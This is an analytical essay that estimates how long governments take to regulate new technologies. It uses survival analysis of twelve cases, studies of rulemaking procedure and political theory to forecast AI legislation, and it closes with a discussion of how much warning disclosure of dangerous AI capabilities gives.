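The table lists twelve pairs of technology and jurisdiction from the earlier sections. Each lag runs from public salience to the first day that a general rule written for the technology applied nationally or across the EU. Rules that the government later revoked, such as the American reporting requirement of 2023, do not count, and neither do rules aimed at a single harm, such as the Take It Down Act. The social media lags start at the end of 2009, the latest plausible date, which makes them as short as they can reasonably be. The table omits the drug laws and the trading halts because their lags start at a disaster.

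| Technology | Jurisdiction | Start | End | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | China | November 2022 | August 2023 | 8.5 |
| Drones | United States | December 2013 | August 2016 | 32 |
| Generative AI | EU | November 2022 | August 2025 | 32 |
| Recombinant DNA | Britain | July 1974 | 1978 | about 48 |
| Generative AI | United States | November 2022 | none by December 2026 | 48+ |
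| Generative AI | Britain | November 2022 | none by December 2026 | 48+ |
| Drones | EU | December 2013 | December 2020 | 84 |
| Recombinant DNA | United States | July 1974 | none by 1983 | 108+ |
| Social media | EU | end of 2009 | August 2023 | 164 |
| Social media | Britain | end of 2009 | March 2025 | 183 |
| Social media | United States | end of 2009 | none by August 2026 | 200+ |
| Aviation | United States | August 1908 | May 1927 | 225 |

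A plus sign marks a right-censored case, for which the figure is only a minimum.

### Why the finished cases look fast

Eight of the twelve cases have finished, with a median lag of 66 months. That is too short to use as a forecast, because slower responses are more likely to be unfinished and so left out of the median. In the case of generative AI, China and the EU finished in a median of about 20 months, while the United States and Britain have each gone 48 months without finishing. Leaving out those two gives a figure of 20 months, which understates how long governments in the sample typically take.

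Treating each unfinished case as if it ended on the last day anyone checked does not help. This also gives a median of 66 months here, because it assigns four cases a lag that is certainly too low.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a better method in 1958. Medical researchers use it when some patients leave a trial, or are still alive when it ends. It takes from each unfinished case the one thing that is known, which is that the case was still waiting at a certain time. The formula is:

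S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every response time up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of cases still without a rule after t months. At each time when a response occurred, d is the number of responses and n is the number of cases still waiting just before that time.

China's rule began to apply at 8.5 months, when all twelve cases were still waiting, so S falls to 11/12, or 0.92. Two of the remaining eleven cases finished at 32 months, and multiplying by 9/11 lowers S to 0.75. The two unfinished AI cases still count among the nine waiting at 48 months. They then drop out because they have not been observed for longer, and six cases are still waiting at 84 months.

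| Months | Still waiting (n) | Responses (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 12 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 11 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 48 | 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 84 | 6 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 164 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 183 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 225 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

S first drops below one half at 164 months, so the Kaplan–Meier median is 13 years and 8 months, about two and a half times the median of the finished cases. The exact figure is unreliable because S falls to 0.56 at seven years and stays there until the EU's social media law almost seven years later, so a true median anywhere in between would fit the data about as well. S reaches zero in the last row only because aviation, the case with the longest record, finished.

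A standard formula from the epidemiologist Major Greenwood gives the variance as S² times the sum of d/(n(n − d)). After four years, the estimated chance of having a rule is 33%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 60%. This interval is too narrow because the formula assumes the cases are independent, and three of the four unfinished ones involve the US Congress.

The method also assumes that a case that drops out of observation was as likely to get a rule soon afterwards as the cases that stayed in. This is doubtful for recombinant DNA in the United States, where the reason for a statute had faded by 1983. Treating a rule that will never come as if it were only late makes the estimated lags too short.

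### The Governance Lag Index

An index from Failure-First, a project on how AI systems and robots fail, shows how misleading a median can be when most cases are unfinished. One version covers 90 failures documented between 2013 and early 2026, including attacks on chatbots and accidents with self-driving cars. It records up to four dates for each failure: the first public documentation, the first non-binding framework to acknowledge it, the first binding law, and the day a regulator became able to enforce that law. *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026) defines the index as the sum of the three intervals between these dates, which is the time from the first date to the last.

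Only nine of the 90 failures reached enforcement. Their median lag was 2,032 days, about five and a half years. The shortest was 65 days, for a recall of Waymo's driverless cars after a near miss with a school bus, and the longest was 3,008 days, for racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. Failure-First discloses the 81 unfinished cases but still gives the median for these nine as the median lag for AI as a whole.

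Including the other 81 could only raise the median or leave it unchanged. Each of them adds to n for as long as it was under observation, which makes d/n smaller and S larger. If all 81 had been under observation for more than 3,008 days, S would never have fallen below 0.9 and there would be no median, but many were too recent for that. A failure documented after the summer of 2020 could not have been under observation for 2,032 days by March 2026, when the count stopped, so it could be among the nine only if the response came sooner than that. A proper estimate requires knowing how long each of the 81 was under observation.

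The end dates are also unreliable. The first version had ten events, which Failure-First warned were too few for statistical conclusions. A later one has 133 entries, but Failure-First considers only one lag fully computable: 1,421 days for prompt injection, an attack in which hostile text overrides an AI system's instructions. Even then, enforcement was still pending. The figure matches the time from September 2022 to 2 August 2026, when the EU's high-risk rules were due to apply. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation postponing them came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. A scheduled date should therefore never count as a response.

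The 133-entry version has two other dating errors. It counts a 3,362-day lag as complete, although the lag ended with non-binding American guidance. It also says the EU's first prohibitions began to apply in February 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) correctly gives the date as February 2025.

Failure-First compares its median for AI, about 67 months, with 12 to 36 months for a new type of aircraft and 36 to 84 months for a new class of drug. The aircraft and drug figures measure how long a regulator that already has rules and staff takes to approve a product, which the manufacturer generally can't sell in the meantime. The AI figure measures the time from the discovery of a fault to the day a regulator could act on it, often with the product already in use. A closer equivalent for aviation would be the 225 months that Americans waited for federal licensing.

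Wedd's comparisons are fairer, though they all begin with a known harm and concern industries that already had regulators. Authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX about four and a half months after its first fatal crash. Congress passed a reform law 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, but one of the law's main provisions, the Volcker Rule on banks' own trading, didn't take effect until 82 months after the collapse. The Waymo recall, the AI case most like the grounding of the 737 MAX, was quicker.

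### Six AI milestones in four jurisdictions

The 2026 study of six AI milestones handled unfinished cases better, marking them as censored at the end of 2025. It measured lags from each capability's announcement, so its lags are not in the table of twelve.

| Jurisdiction | Median months to first binding rule | Other median in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.2 | 31 |
| EU | 32.1 to 62.2 | at least 62 |
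| United States | not reached | not reached |
| Britain | not reached | not reached |

"Not reached" means too few milestones had a binding rule for the estimate to fall to one half. Individual lags varied widely within a country. China took 5 months for GPT-4 and about 9.5 months for self-driving vehicles, while the United States took 24 months for self-driving vehicles. No jurisdiction had a binding rule aimed at protein prediction.

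The second set of medians comes from an analysis that collapsed the milestones, probably by merging those covered by the same rule. China's lags for ChatGPT and GPT-4 both end with the measures of August 2023, so counting those measures once removes a short lag and raises the median. The EU's two bounds also appear to come from one law, whose duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. That was 32.1 months after ChatGPT's release and 62.2 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, an earlier language model, in May 2020.

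The lower figures are better for estimating how soon some rule will cover a particular model, since a law already in preparation may cover it. The merged figures are a better guide to how long a government takes to make a new rule, but a median from so few rules could easily be wrong by a year or more.

### Errors that remain

All twelve cases in the table are famous. Historians and lawyers wrote about them because a law passed or an attempt to pass one failed, and much less has been written about technologies that the public noticed but legislators ignored. The table therefore probably makes governments look faster than they are. But it also excludes narrow laws, some of which passed very quickly, such as Australia's ban on violent videos.

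The EU's AI Act should count as one case because it reflects a single legislative decision. Each of its duties could supply a separate end date. The last is 31 December 2030, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists for AI in certain large-scale IT systems, 97 months after ChatGPT's release. The Act could also be split into 27 cases, one for each member state. Treating the duties or the member states as independent cases would enlarge the small sample, but it would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

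A researcher can also shorten the estimated lag by counting weak rules as responses. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal AI documents, both proposed and enacted. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described detailed measures against it. They report that several documents took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. The slowest, at 664 days, concerned a weather service fellowship programme and named AI as a possible research priority. Another, at 445 days, set up AI training for government purchasing staff. Neither restrains AI developers. These intervals leave out bills that died and the years before anyone proposed a bill.

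A single coding decision can change the estimate by years. If the American reporting requirement of 2023 counted as a response, even though it lasted only about a year, generative AI in the United States would become a finished case at 14 months, and the Kaplan–Meier median for the twelve cases would fall from 164 months to 84. Starting the social media clock in September 2006, when Facebook opened to the public, would instead raise the median to 203 months. With so few cases, choices about which reasonable people could disagree can put the median anywhere from 7 to 17 years.

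### The estimate for each kind of response

Institutions respond fastest when they use authority they already have. Older aviation rules covered drones from the first day. The export-control order came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Italy's order came four months after ChatGPT. The American reporting requirement took 14 months, and the FTC's case against GeoCities came 29 months after the first report on children's data. After nine years, American health officials had still not applied their communicable-disease powers to recombinant DNA. The Kaplan–Meier median of these six cases is four months. The true median is probably longer, because people seldom write about powers that nobody used.

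A settled outcome also comes some time after a first order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the Italian data protection authority's terms for lifting its order, and also required OpenAI to submit, by 31 May, a plan for checking users' ages. The authority's investigation continued, and the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) came 23 months after ChatGPT's release.

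New statutes take longer than the table of twelve cases suggests, because three of the quickest rules in it were regulations under existing statutes: those for AI in China, drones in the United States and recombinant DNA in Britain. Without them, the estimated chance of a rule is 11% within five years and 26% within ten. These estimates are somewhat too low for a forecast, because they exclude narrow statutes such as COPPA, which applied after 49 months, and state laws such as California's SB 53, which applied after 37 months.

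Institutions take longer still to build working capacity under a new statute. For the five online laws compared earlier, the Kaplan–Meier median from the date a law starts to apply to its first penalty is 18 months, with Australia's age limit as the one case that has not yet produced a penalty. A first penalty is an easy test of working capacity, so 18 months is a minimum allowance.

The probabilities below are judgements based on these figures, with time measured from when the technology becomes publicly salient. The range in brackets shows how far a reasonable person might move each probability.

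| Response | Within 6 months | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order under existing authority, if a suitable power exists | 40% (25–60%) | 60% (45–75%) | 75% (60–90%) | 80% (65–90%) |
| New statute applies | 2% (0–5%) | 10% (3–20%) | 30% (15–45%) | 45% (30–60%) |
| Working capacity under a new statute | under 1% | 5% (1–10%) | 20% (10–35%) | 40% (25–50%) |

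These figures apply to a national government or the EU when the forecaster knows nothing else about the technology. The chance of a new statute within two years should be lower for the US Congress, which had passed no general law in any of its three unfinished cases. The first row is a better guide than the second for a Chinese regulator writing rules under existing statutes.

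## What shortens or lengthens the lag

The estimates above assume the forecaster knows nothing specific about the technology. Procedure is a sensible place to start improving them. A government that has decided to act must still complete the steps the law requires, and these set a minimum lag unless an emergency power lets officials skip them.

### How long an American regulation takes

The basic procedure of proposal, public comment and final rule dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Later laws, court rulings and presidential orders added more steps. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office, sets them out for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work:

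1. OSHA announces that it is working on a hazard and meets employers and workers.
2. Its staff and contractors visit workplaces to find out, industry by industry, whether employers could make the necessary changes and afford them. If they need a survey, designing it and getting White House approval takes at least a year.
3. OSHA estimates costs and benefits. If the rule would weigh heavily on many small businesses, it also consults a panel of them, which takes several months.
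4. The White House budget office reviews the draft, and OSHA publishes it as a proposal.
5. The public comments, and OSHA usually holds hearings with cross-examination.
6. The budget office reviews the final version before OSHA publishes it. Opponents then have 60 days to challenge it in court.

GAO timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months, including 39 months after the proposal. The slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years. The quickest, which updated exposure limits for many chemicals, took 15 months, but a court later struck it down.

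OSHA is unusually slow. In an earlier study of 16 major rules from several agencies, GAO found that rules took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14. Towns (2009) gives that study's averages by agency: about one year for the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven for the Food and Drug Administration. Each agency's average is based on only a handful of rules.

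Deadlines seem to shorten the lag. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months, compared with about 100 for the other 49. But Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from steps such as public comment, so the deadlines themselves probably account for only part of the difference.

### The dispute over ossification

Many American legal scholars believe that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements to rule-making that agencies can no longer make necessary rules in a reasonable time, a problem they call "ossification". *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. Before 1976 the department finished about 90% of these rules within a year of proposing them. From 1976 it finished about 65% within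 a year and took two years to reach 90%. However, it completed almost the same share of its proposals in both periods (89% and 88%), and only 17 rules took five years or more.

Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for serious ossification is weak, and suggest that some of the extra time was well spent. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had begun to answer public comments properly. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), an earlier study of all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, found that procedural requirements might speed rules up at first, although the effect may reverse as a proposal ages.

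Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replies that the ossification thesis was only about controversial rules with high stakes. Agencies issue roughly a hundred of these a year, along with thousands of routine ones. Pierce also objects that Yackee and Yackee measured time only from a rule's proposal. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution found that the agency spent about four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards. Pierce applies this ratio to the Interior Department and suggests that most of its rules took six to eight years in total. That extrapolation is hard to reconcile with Pierce's point that routine rules are quick, but the objection to the start date is sound. OSHA also spent more than half its rulemaking time on work before the proposal.

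One side describes typical rules and the other important ones, so they disagree less than they appear to. A first rule for a new technology is likely to be important, so Pierce's longer durations are the better guide. The cause of the delay is less certain. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and the time a rule took, and the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that the problem is far from government-wide. For a contested American regulation with no deadline or interim rule, four to eight years from the start of work is a reasonable estimate, and the FAA's general drone rule took about eight.

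### From proposal to application in the EU

An EU law usually begins as a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend it and usually settle their differences in private talks with the Commission, called trilogues. Parliament and the Council adopted 86% of proposals at first reading between 2019 and 2024, according to *Adoption of OLP acts* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Those laws took 17 months on average, while laws that went to a second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

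These averages include many minor laws and measure only the time to adoption. The Digital Services Act applied in full 38 months after the Commission proposed it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied 51 months after the proposal, although Parliament and the Council agreed the Act at first reading. A forecast for a contested EU law should therefore allow three to four years from proposal to application, plus the time the Commission needs to write the proposal.

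EU institutions can move much faster when they want to. The regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules came into force about eight months after the Commission proposed it. It had to take effect before the rules' original deadline, and it relieved companies of work.

National parliaments have no comparable minimum. Australia's passed its law on violent videos in less than three weeks, so delays in passing statutes are mostly political.

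### Existing authority

Drones are the clearest example of existing authority shortening the lag, because Americans and Europeans noticed them at about the same time. The FAA already had the power to regulate drones, and it had a general rule in force after 32 months. The EU took 84 months, partly because it first had to acquire that power.

Having the power to act does not guarantee speed. OSHA has been able to tighten its limits on silica dust, which scars the lungs, since the early 1970s. In 2012 a witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, that even in the best case a new rule would come 41 years after the process began. OSHA can also issue temporary emergency standards without the usual steps, but GAO found that the agency had not done so since 1983, because it struggled to gather the evidence the law requires.

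### Drafted bills and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why governments ignore some proposals for years and then adopt them in weeks. He described three "streams" that run largely separately: problems that officials notice, policies that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A major change becomes likely when a policy window opens and someone joins the three streams. Windows close quickly, so people who start drafting a proposal after one has opened will often miss it.

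Kingdon's theory predicts a short lag if a draft law is ready when a policy window opens, and otherwise a wait for the next window. Thalidomide fits this well, since Congress was already considering a drug bill and passed it within three months of the news, while Britain had no bill and took about ten years. But having a draft does not settle disagreements, as the long deadlock over oil-spill liability showed. The theory is also hard to test, because after any law passes it is easy to say that a window was open.

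### Focusing events and public attention

Kreps compares Congress to a fire brigade that waits for an alarm, and argues that the public rarely raises one over technology. A disaster with identifiable victims is one of the events most likely to make Congress act, because legislators can name the people they are trying to protect and opponents find it awkward to argue for delay.

Institutions may respond faster to deaths that happen together than to deaths spread over time. In November 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men, and President Nixon signed a mine safety law 13 months later. OSHA estimated that a stricter limit on silica exposure would prevent about 60 deaths a year, but those workers die one at a time, often long after the exposure, and their deaths never prompted as fast a response. The comparison is imperfect because Congress wrote the mining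 law, while OSHA had to write the silica rule.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that public attention follows a cycle. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, and people are confident that the government can solve the problem. Interest fades as they realise what a solution would cost, and another problem takes its place. Any agencies and laws created by then usually survive. If Downs is right, a law is most likely soon after a technology becomes salient, and a technology that isn't regulated then may stay unregulated for a long time.

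Recombinant DNA fits this pattern, since the 1977 bills failed and Congress lost interest. Social media does not fit it, since public concern returned in several waves and European governments legislated at least eight years after the technology became salient.

In their 1993 theory of "punctuated equilibrium", Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a small group of officials and interested companies usually controls an issue and keeps policy stable. When outsiders manage to redefine the issue or move it to a different institution, attention attracts more attention and policy changes abruptly. The theory predicts long waits and sudden bursts of change, so an average lag will describe few actual cases.

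Yackee and Yackee's data contain such a burst. The Bureau of Mines had typically proposed three or four rules a year, but after the new mining law it proposed 11 in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972. AI regulation showed the same pattern after ChatGPT, when monthly regulatory events rose more than sixfold. The theory gives little indication of when a burst will come, which limits its use in forecasting.

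Downs's cycle also implies that a government that has already waited for years has become less likely to act, while Baumgartner and Jones allow for pressure to build until policy changes. The twelve cases used for the estimate don't settle which is right. Over the first four years of each case, governments made four rules in a combined 42 years of waiting. After that, they made another four in a combined 56 years. The rate fell slightly, but with so few cases this could easily be chance.

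The summer of 2026 shows that alarming events do not always lead to quick legislation. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes growing concern in Congress after AI agents carried out cyberattacks. Senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Yet *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only measure that could plausibly pass by then was a fairly weak one on AI's electricity costs. The attacks had few identifiable human victims, and the election left little time.

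### Industry support and opposition

Companies usually know more about a new technology than legislators do, and they can afford to lobby. They may still want regulation if it reassures customers or replaces many local rules with one national rule. In California, the same senator introduced two frontier AI bills a year apart. Several large AI companies opposed the first, SB 1047, which failed, but Anthropic endorsed the less demanding SB 53, which became law. The effect of industry support is hard to isolate in cases like this because legislators often win that support by weakening the bill.

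Support from industry can lengthen the wait for a strong rule. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. A forecaster should therefore ask which rule companies support, as well as whether they support one.

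### Actors who can block a law

George Tsebelis, a political scientist, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. His theory, developed in the 1990s, is that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart. It predicts that such systems will take longer to pass laws and that those laws will last longer, which fits the difference in durability between AI statutes and executive orders.

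*A Race for the Regs* finds that American agencies between 1997 and 2014 finished rules faster when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and faster still if the rule had a statutory deadline. Comparing rules within one country is a better test than comparing China with the United States, which differ in many other ways.

Having few veto players allows a government to act quickly but doesn't make it want to. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces few obstacles, yet Britain took over 15 years to regulate social media and still has no frontier AI statute. The EU regulated general-purpose AI in 32 months, even though its Parliament and most of its national governments had to agree.

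Conflict between central and local government can also delay a response, because legislators who agree on what a rule should require may disagree about whether it should override local ones. Britain had binding national rules on recombinant DNA after about four years, whereas Congress spent much of 1977 and 1978 arguing over the powers of places like Cambridge, Massachusetts. But local rules can also encourage a national law, since companies dislike following many different ones.

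Both effects are visible in the current AI bills. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift. It removes an obstacle for supporters of state regulation, but it also removes one of the main reasons for companies to want a federal law.

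### Technical staff and competition between countries

Officials who understand a technology can write rules faster and defend them better in court. GAO contrasts OSHA with the agency that regulates mines, whose inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year. OSHA's rule-writers can usually visit a workplace for research only if the employer agrees.

Budgets are a rough measure of staff. Within the Interior Department, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Land Management received more money from the mid-1970s and issued more rules, while the National Park Service and the Bureau of Indian Affairs received less and issued fewer. But Congress was also paying more attention to wildlife and less to Indian affairs, so the money may not have caused the difference in rulemaking.

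Legislators have less expertise than agencies. Kreps notes that only 7% of members of the Congress elected in 2016 had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. But even an experienced regulator can need stronger legal powers, as Australia's online safety regulator did.

Competition between countries can lengthen or shorten the lag. Fear of losing America's technological lead delayed President Trump's AI order, whereas the wish to be first probably sped up the creation of the American and British AI safety institutes. Competition does not always prevent regulation, since China brought in binding AI rules within nine months of ChatGPT's release while trying to catch up with American companies. None of the cases here isolates the effect of competition.

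### Whether lags are getting shorter

Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Accountability in AI* that the EU was moving towards regulating AI about twice as fast as it had for data protection. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published data protection principles in 1980, and the EU adopted a directive 15 years later. The OECD published AI principles in 2019, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act two years later.

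The end dates aren't comparable, because one is an adopted law and the other a proposal. Measuring both to the day the rules applied gives 18 years for data protection. For AI, it gives about six years to the first prohibitions and eight and a half to most of the high-risk rules, if those start on time, so AI regulation still looks two to three times as fast. But the OECD's principles are a poor start date because they were an official response, and Sweden had already passed a data protection law in 1973. Percy and colleagues acknowledge that the OECD may have been late on data protection and early on AI.

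The institutional response to AI looks even faster if soft law is counted. Percy and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Gary Marchant and a colleague later compiled a list of 634 soft-law programmes for AI. Marchant reports in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that about two-thirds of them had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance.

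Marchant prefers soft law to waiting, and points out that the United States had no law specifically for nanotechnology after 15 years of discussion. Some soft law works. For example, leading journals refuse to publish stem-cell research that does not follow agreed standards, which gives scientists a strong reason to comply. But issuing principles faster is not evidence that binding rules are arriving sooner.

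A fairer test compares cases at the same age, here about four years after the technology became salient. Of the twelve cases used for the estimate, six became salient before 2010, and only one of those, recombinant DNA in Britain, had a general binding rule by that age. Three of the six more recent cases, which concern drones and AI, had one. The apparent improvement could be due to chance. If the four quick rules were distributed at random among the twelve cases, the recent group would have at least three of them about 27% of the time.

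Procedures have not become clearly faster or slower:

- OSHA's standards averaged 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. The first figure is artificially low because OSHA opened only in 1971, so a standard finished in 1983 could not have taken more than 12 years.
- American rules with large economic effects took 3.8 years in 2016, compared with a usual 2.4, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. But 2016 was President Obama's last full year in office, and a departing administration may finish many old proposals at once, which raises the average.
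- EU laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average between 2019 and 2024, one month less than in the previous five years.

The evidence is too weak to justify shortening an estimate simply because a technology is new.

### A procedure for adjusting the estimate

The forecaster should first decide which kind of response matters. If an agency already has a suitable power, the estimates for orders under existing authority apply, and the forecaster may not need to predict a statute. For a new statute, the forecaster converts the general probability from the earlier table to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Each check below multiplies these odds.

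| Check, in order | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Could the law apply by the date in question, on the shortest realistic timetable? | No change | Stop: the chance is close to zero |
| Does everyone able to block the law want it? | × 1.5 | × 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Is a full text ready, with support from more than one party? | × 1.5 to 2.5 | × 0.7 |
| Has there been a focusing event in the past year? | × 1.2 to 2, highest with identifiable victims | No change |
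| Do the leading companies want this law? | × 1.2 to 1.5 | × 0.5 to 0.8, or no change if they are divided |
| Is the division of power between central and local government settled? | No change | × 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Does competition with other countries favour acting? | × 1.1 | × 0.8, or no change if it pulls both ways |

These multipliers are judgements, because the cases are too few and too different to calculate them from. Blocking comes early in the list because one hostile veto player can make the other factors irrelevant. The factors also overlap, as when a disaster persuades companies to support a bill, so the combined adjustment should not lengthen or shorten the lag more than fourfold. Technical staff mainly affect the capacity lag. If the law needs a new regulator, the forecaster should add at least 18 months after the law starts to apply.

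### A federal AI statute after the 2026 elections

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a federal statute will require frontier developers to test their models, report on them or delay their release. AI has been salient for four years without such a statute, so the general probabilities need adjusting. Interpolating from the earlier table gives a 23% chance of a statute within four years and 33% within six. If none came in the first four years, the chance of one in the fifth or sixth is (33 − 23) / (100 − 23), or 13%, which is odds of 0.15.

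The timetable is feasible but tight for some bills. Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply 18 months after the president signs it, so he would have to sign it by the end of June 2027 for those parts to apply in time. California's SB 53 applied three months after the governor signed it, and a federal law with a similar delay could pass as late as September 2028.

Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). They will still need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate on most bills, and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that legislation must get past an administration that prefers light regulation. But President Trump may accept some kind of law, since his administration has already restricted the release of models. Hashim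 and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise the current approach. A multiplier of 0.6 seems fair.

Congress has three serious texts to work from, and Republicans have backed at least two of them at some stage, which justifies doubling the odds. A higher figure would be hard to defend, because none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by September.

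The cyberattacks of 2026 count as focusing events, but they had few identifiable victims, so they merit a multiplier of only 1.3. The companies are divided about what they want, and competition with China gives politicians arguments on both sides, so neither changes the odds. The dispute over state laws has quieted since June but isn't over. In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) asked the Senate for binding federal standards that would leave states free to go further. If the bills keep that approach, some companies and Republicans may withdraw their support, so a multiplier of 0.8 is reasonable.

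Together these adjustments multiply the odds by about 1.25, raising the probability from 13% to about 16%. Other reasonable choices would give between 7% and 35%. The chance that the president signs such a statute by the end of 2028 is higher, perhaps 25%, because a law signed that year might not apply until later.

The president's position affects the result more than any other factor. If he publicly backed a particular bill and its supporters had 60 votes in the Senate, the multiplier for blocking would rise from 0.6 to 1.5, and the probability would roughly double to 32%. Even then, if the law began to apply at the end of 2028, the new regulator would be unlikely to have working capacity before mid-2030.

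## How much warning a disclosure has to give

A developer that finds a dangerous capability today can't count on a federal statute before the end of 2028, but it can choose when to disclose. An earlier disclosure gives institutions more time, and a simple calculation shows roughly what that time is worth. It uses three quantities:

- D is the date of disclosure.
- H is the date by which others could misuse a comparable capability, or by which it could do harm itself.
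- L is the response lag, counted from public salience.

The warning time is W = H − D. A response is timely if it arrives by H, so:

Chance of a timely response = chance that disclosure produces salience × chance that L is at most W

Suppose a company discloses a capability in January and expects others to have it by October. W, the time between the two, is nine months. If the public takes two months to notice, seven months are left for a response. Orders and statutes have different lags, so each needs its own calculation.

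The formula leaves out official action that doesn't depend on public attention. For example, the export controls on Claude Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon's researchers, not public alarm. A forecaster can include such cases by adding the chance that the public doesn't notice the disclosure, multiplied by the chance that officials act in time anyway. The formula also counts an order that arrives on time but restrains the wrong thing.

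Disclosure can itself bring H forward by showing rivals what is possible. When Anthropic reviewed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust, which may make such a disclosure less persuasive.

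### The internal-public gap

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in 2025 that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is publicly announced. He gave no data for the guess, which appears in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release, which is in the middle of that range. The gap for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 42 days and probably less than three months.

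Kokotajlo expects companies to keep their most capable systems secret for longer, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down, and because automated research will leave fewer employees who know enough to leak. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 interviewees gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release.

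The interviewees also described pressures to disclose, including the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting. But a company can earn revenue without revealing its best model. One interviewee expected companies to keep a large model private and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. The public would then see a weaker version and might never learn what the original could do.

### Estimating H

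Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough basis for estimating H, because their makers can't stop users from removing the safeguards. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary by a factor of two or more:

- On a general index of capability, the average delay since January 2026 has been four months, according to the research group Epoch AI.
- In hacking skills it is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
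- On private benchmarks it is eight to ten months, according to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis.

The private benchmarks may be the better guide to general ability because developers have less opportunity to train for them. For a hacking capability, the middle estimate is the most relevant.

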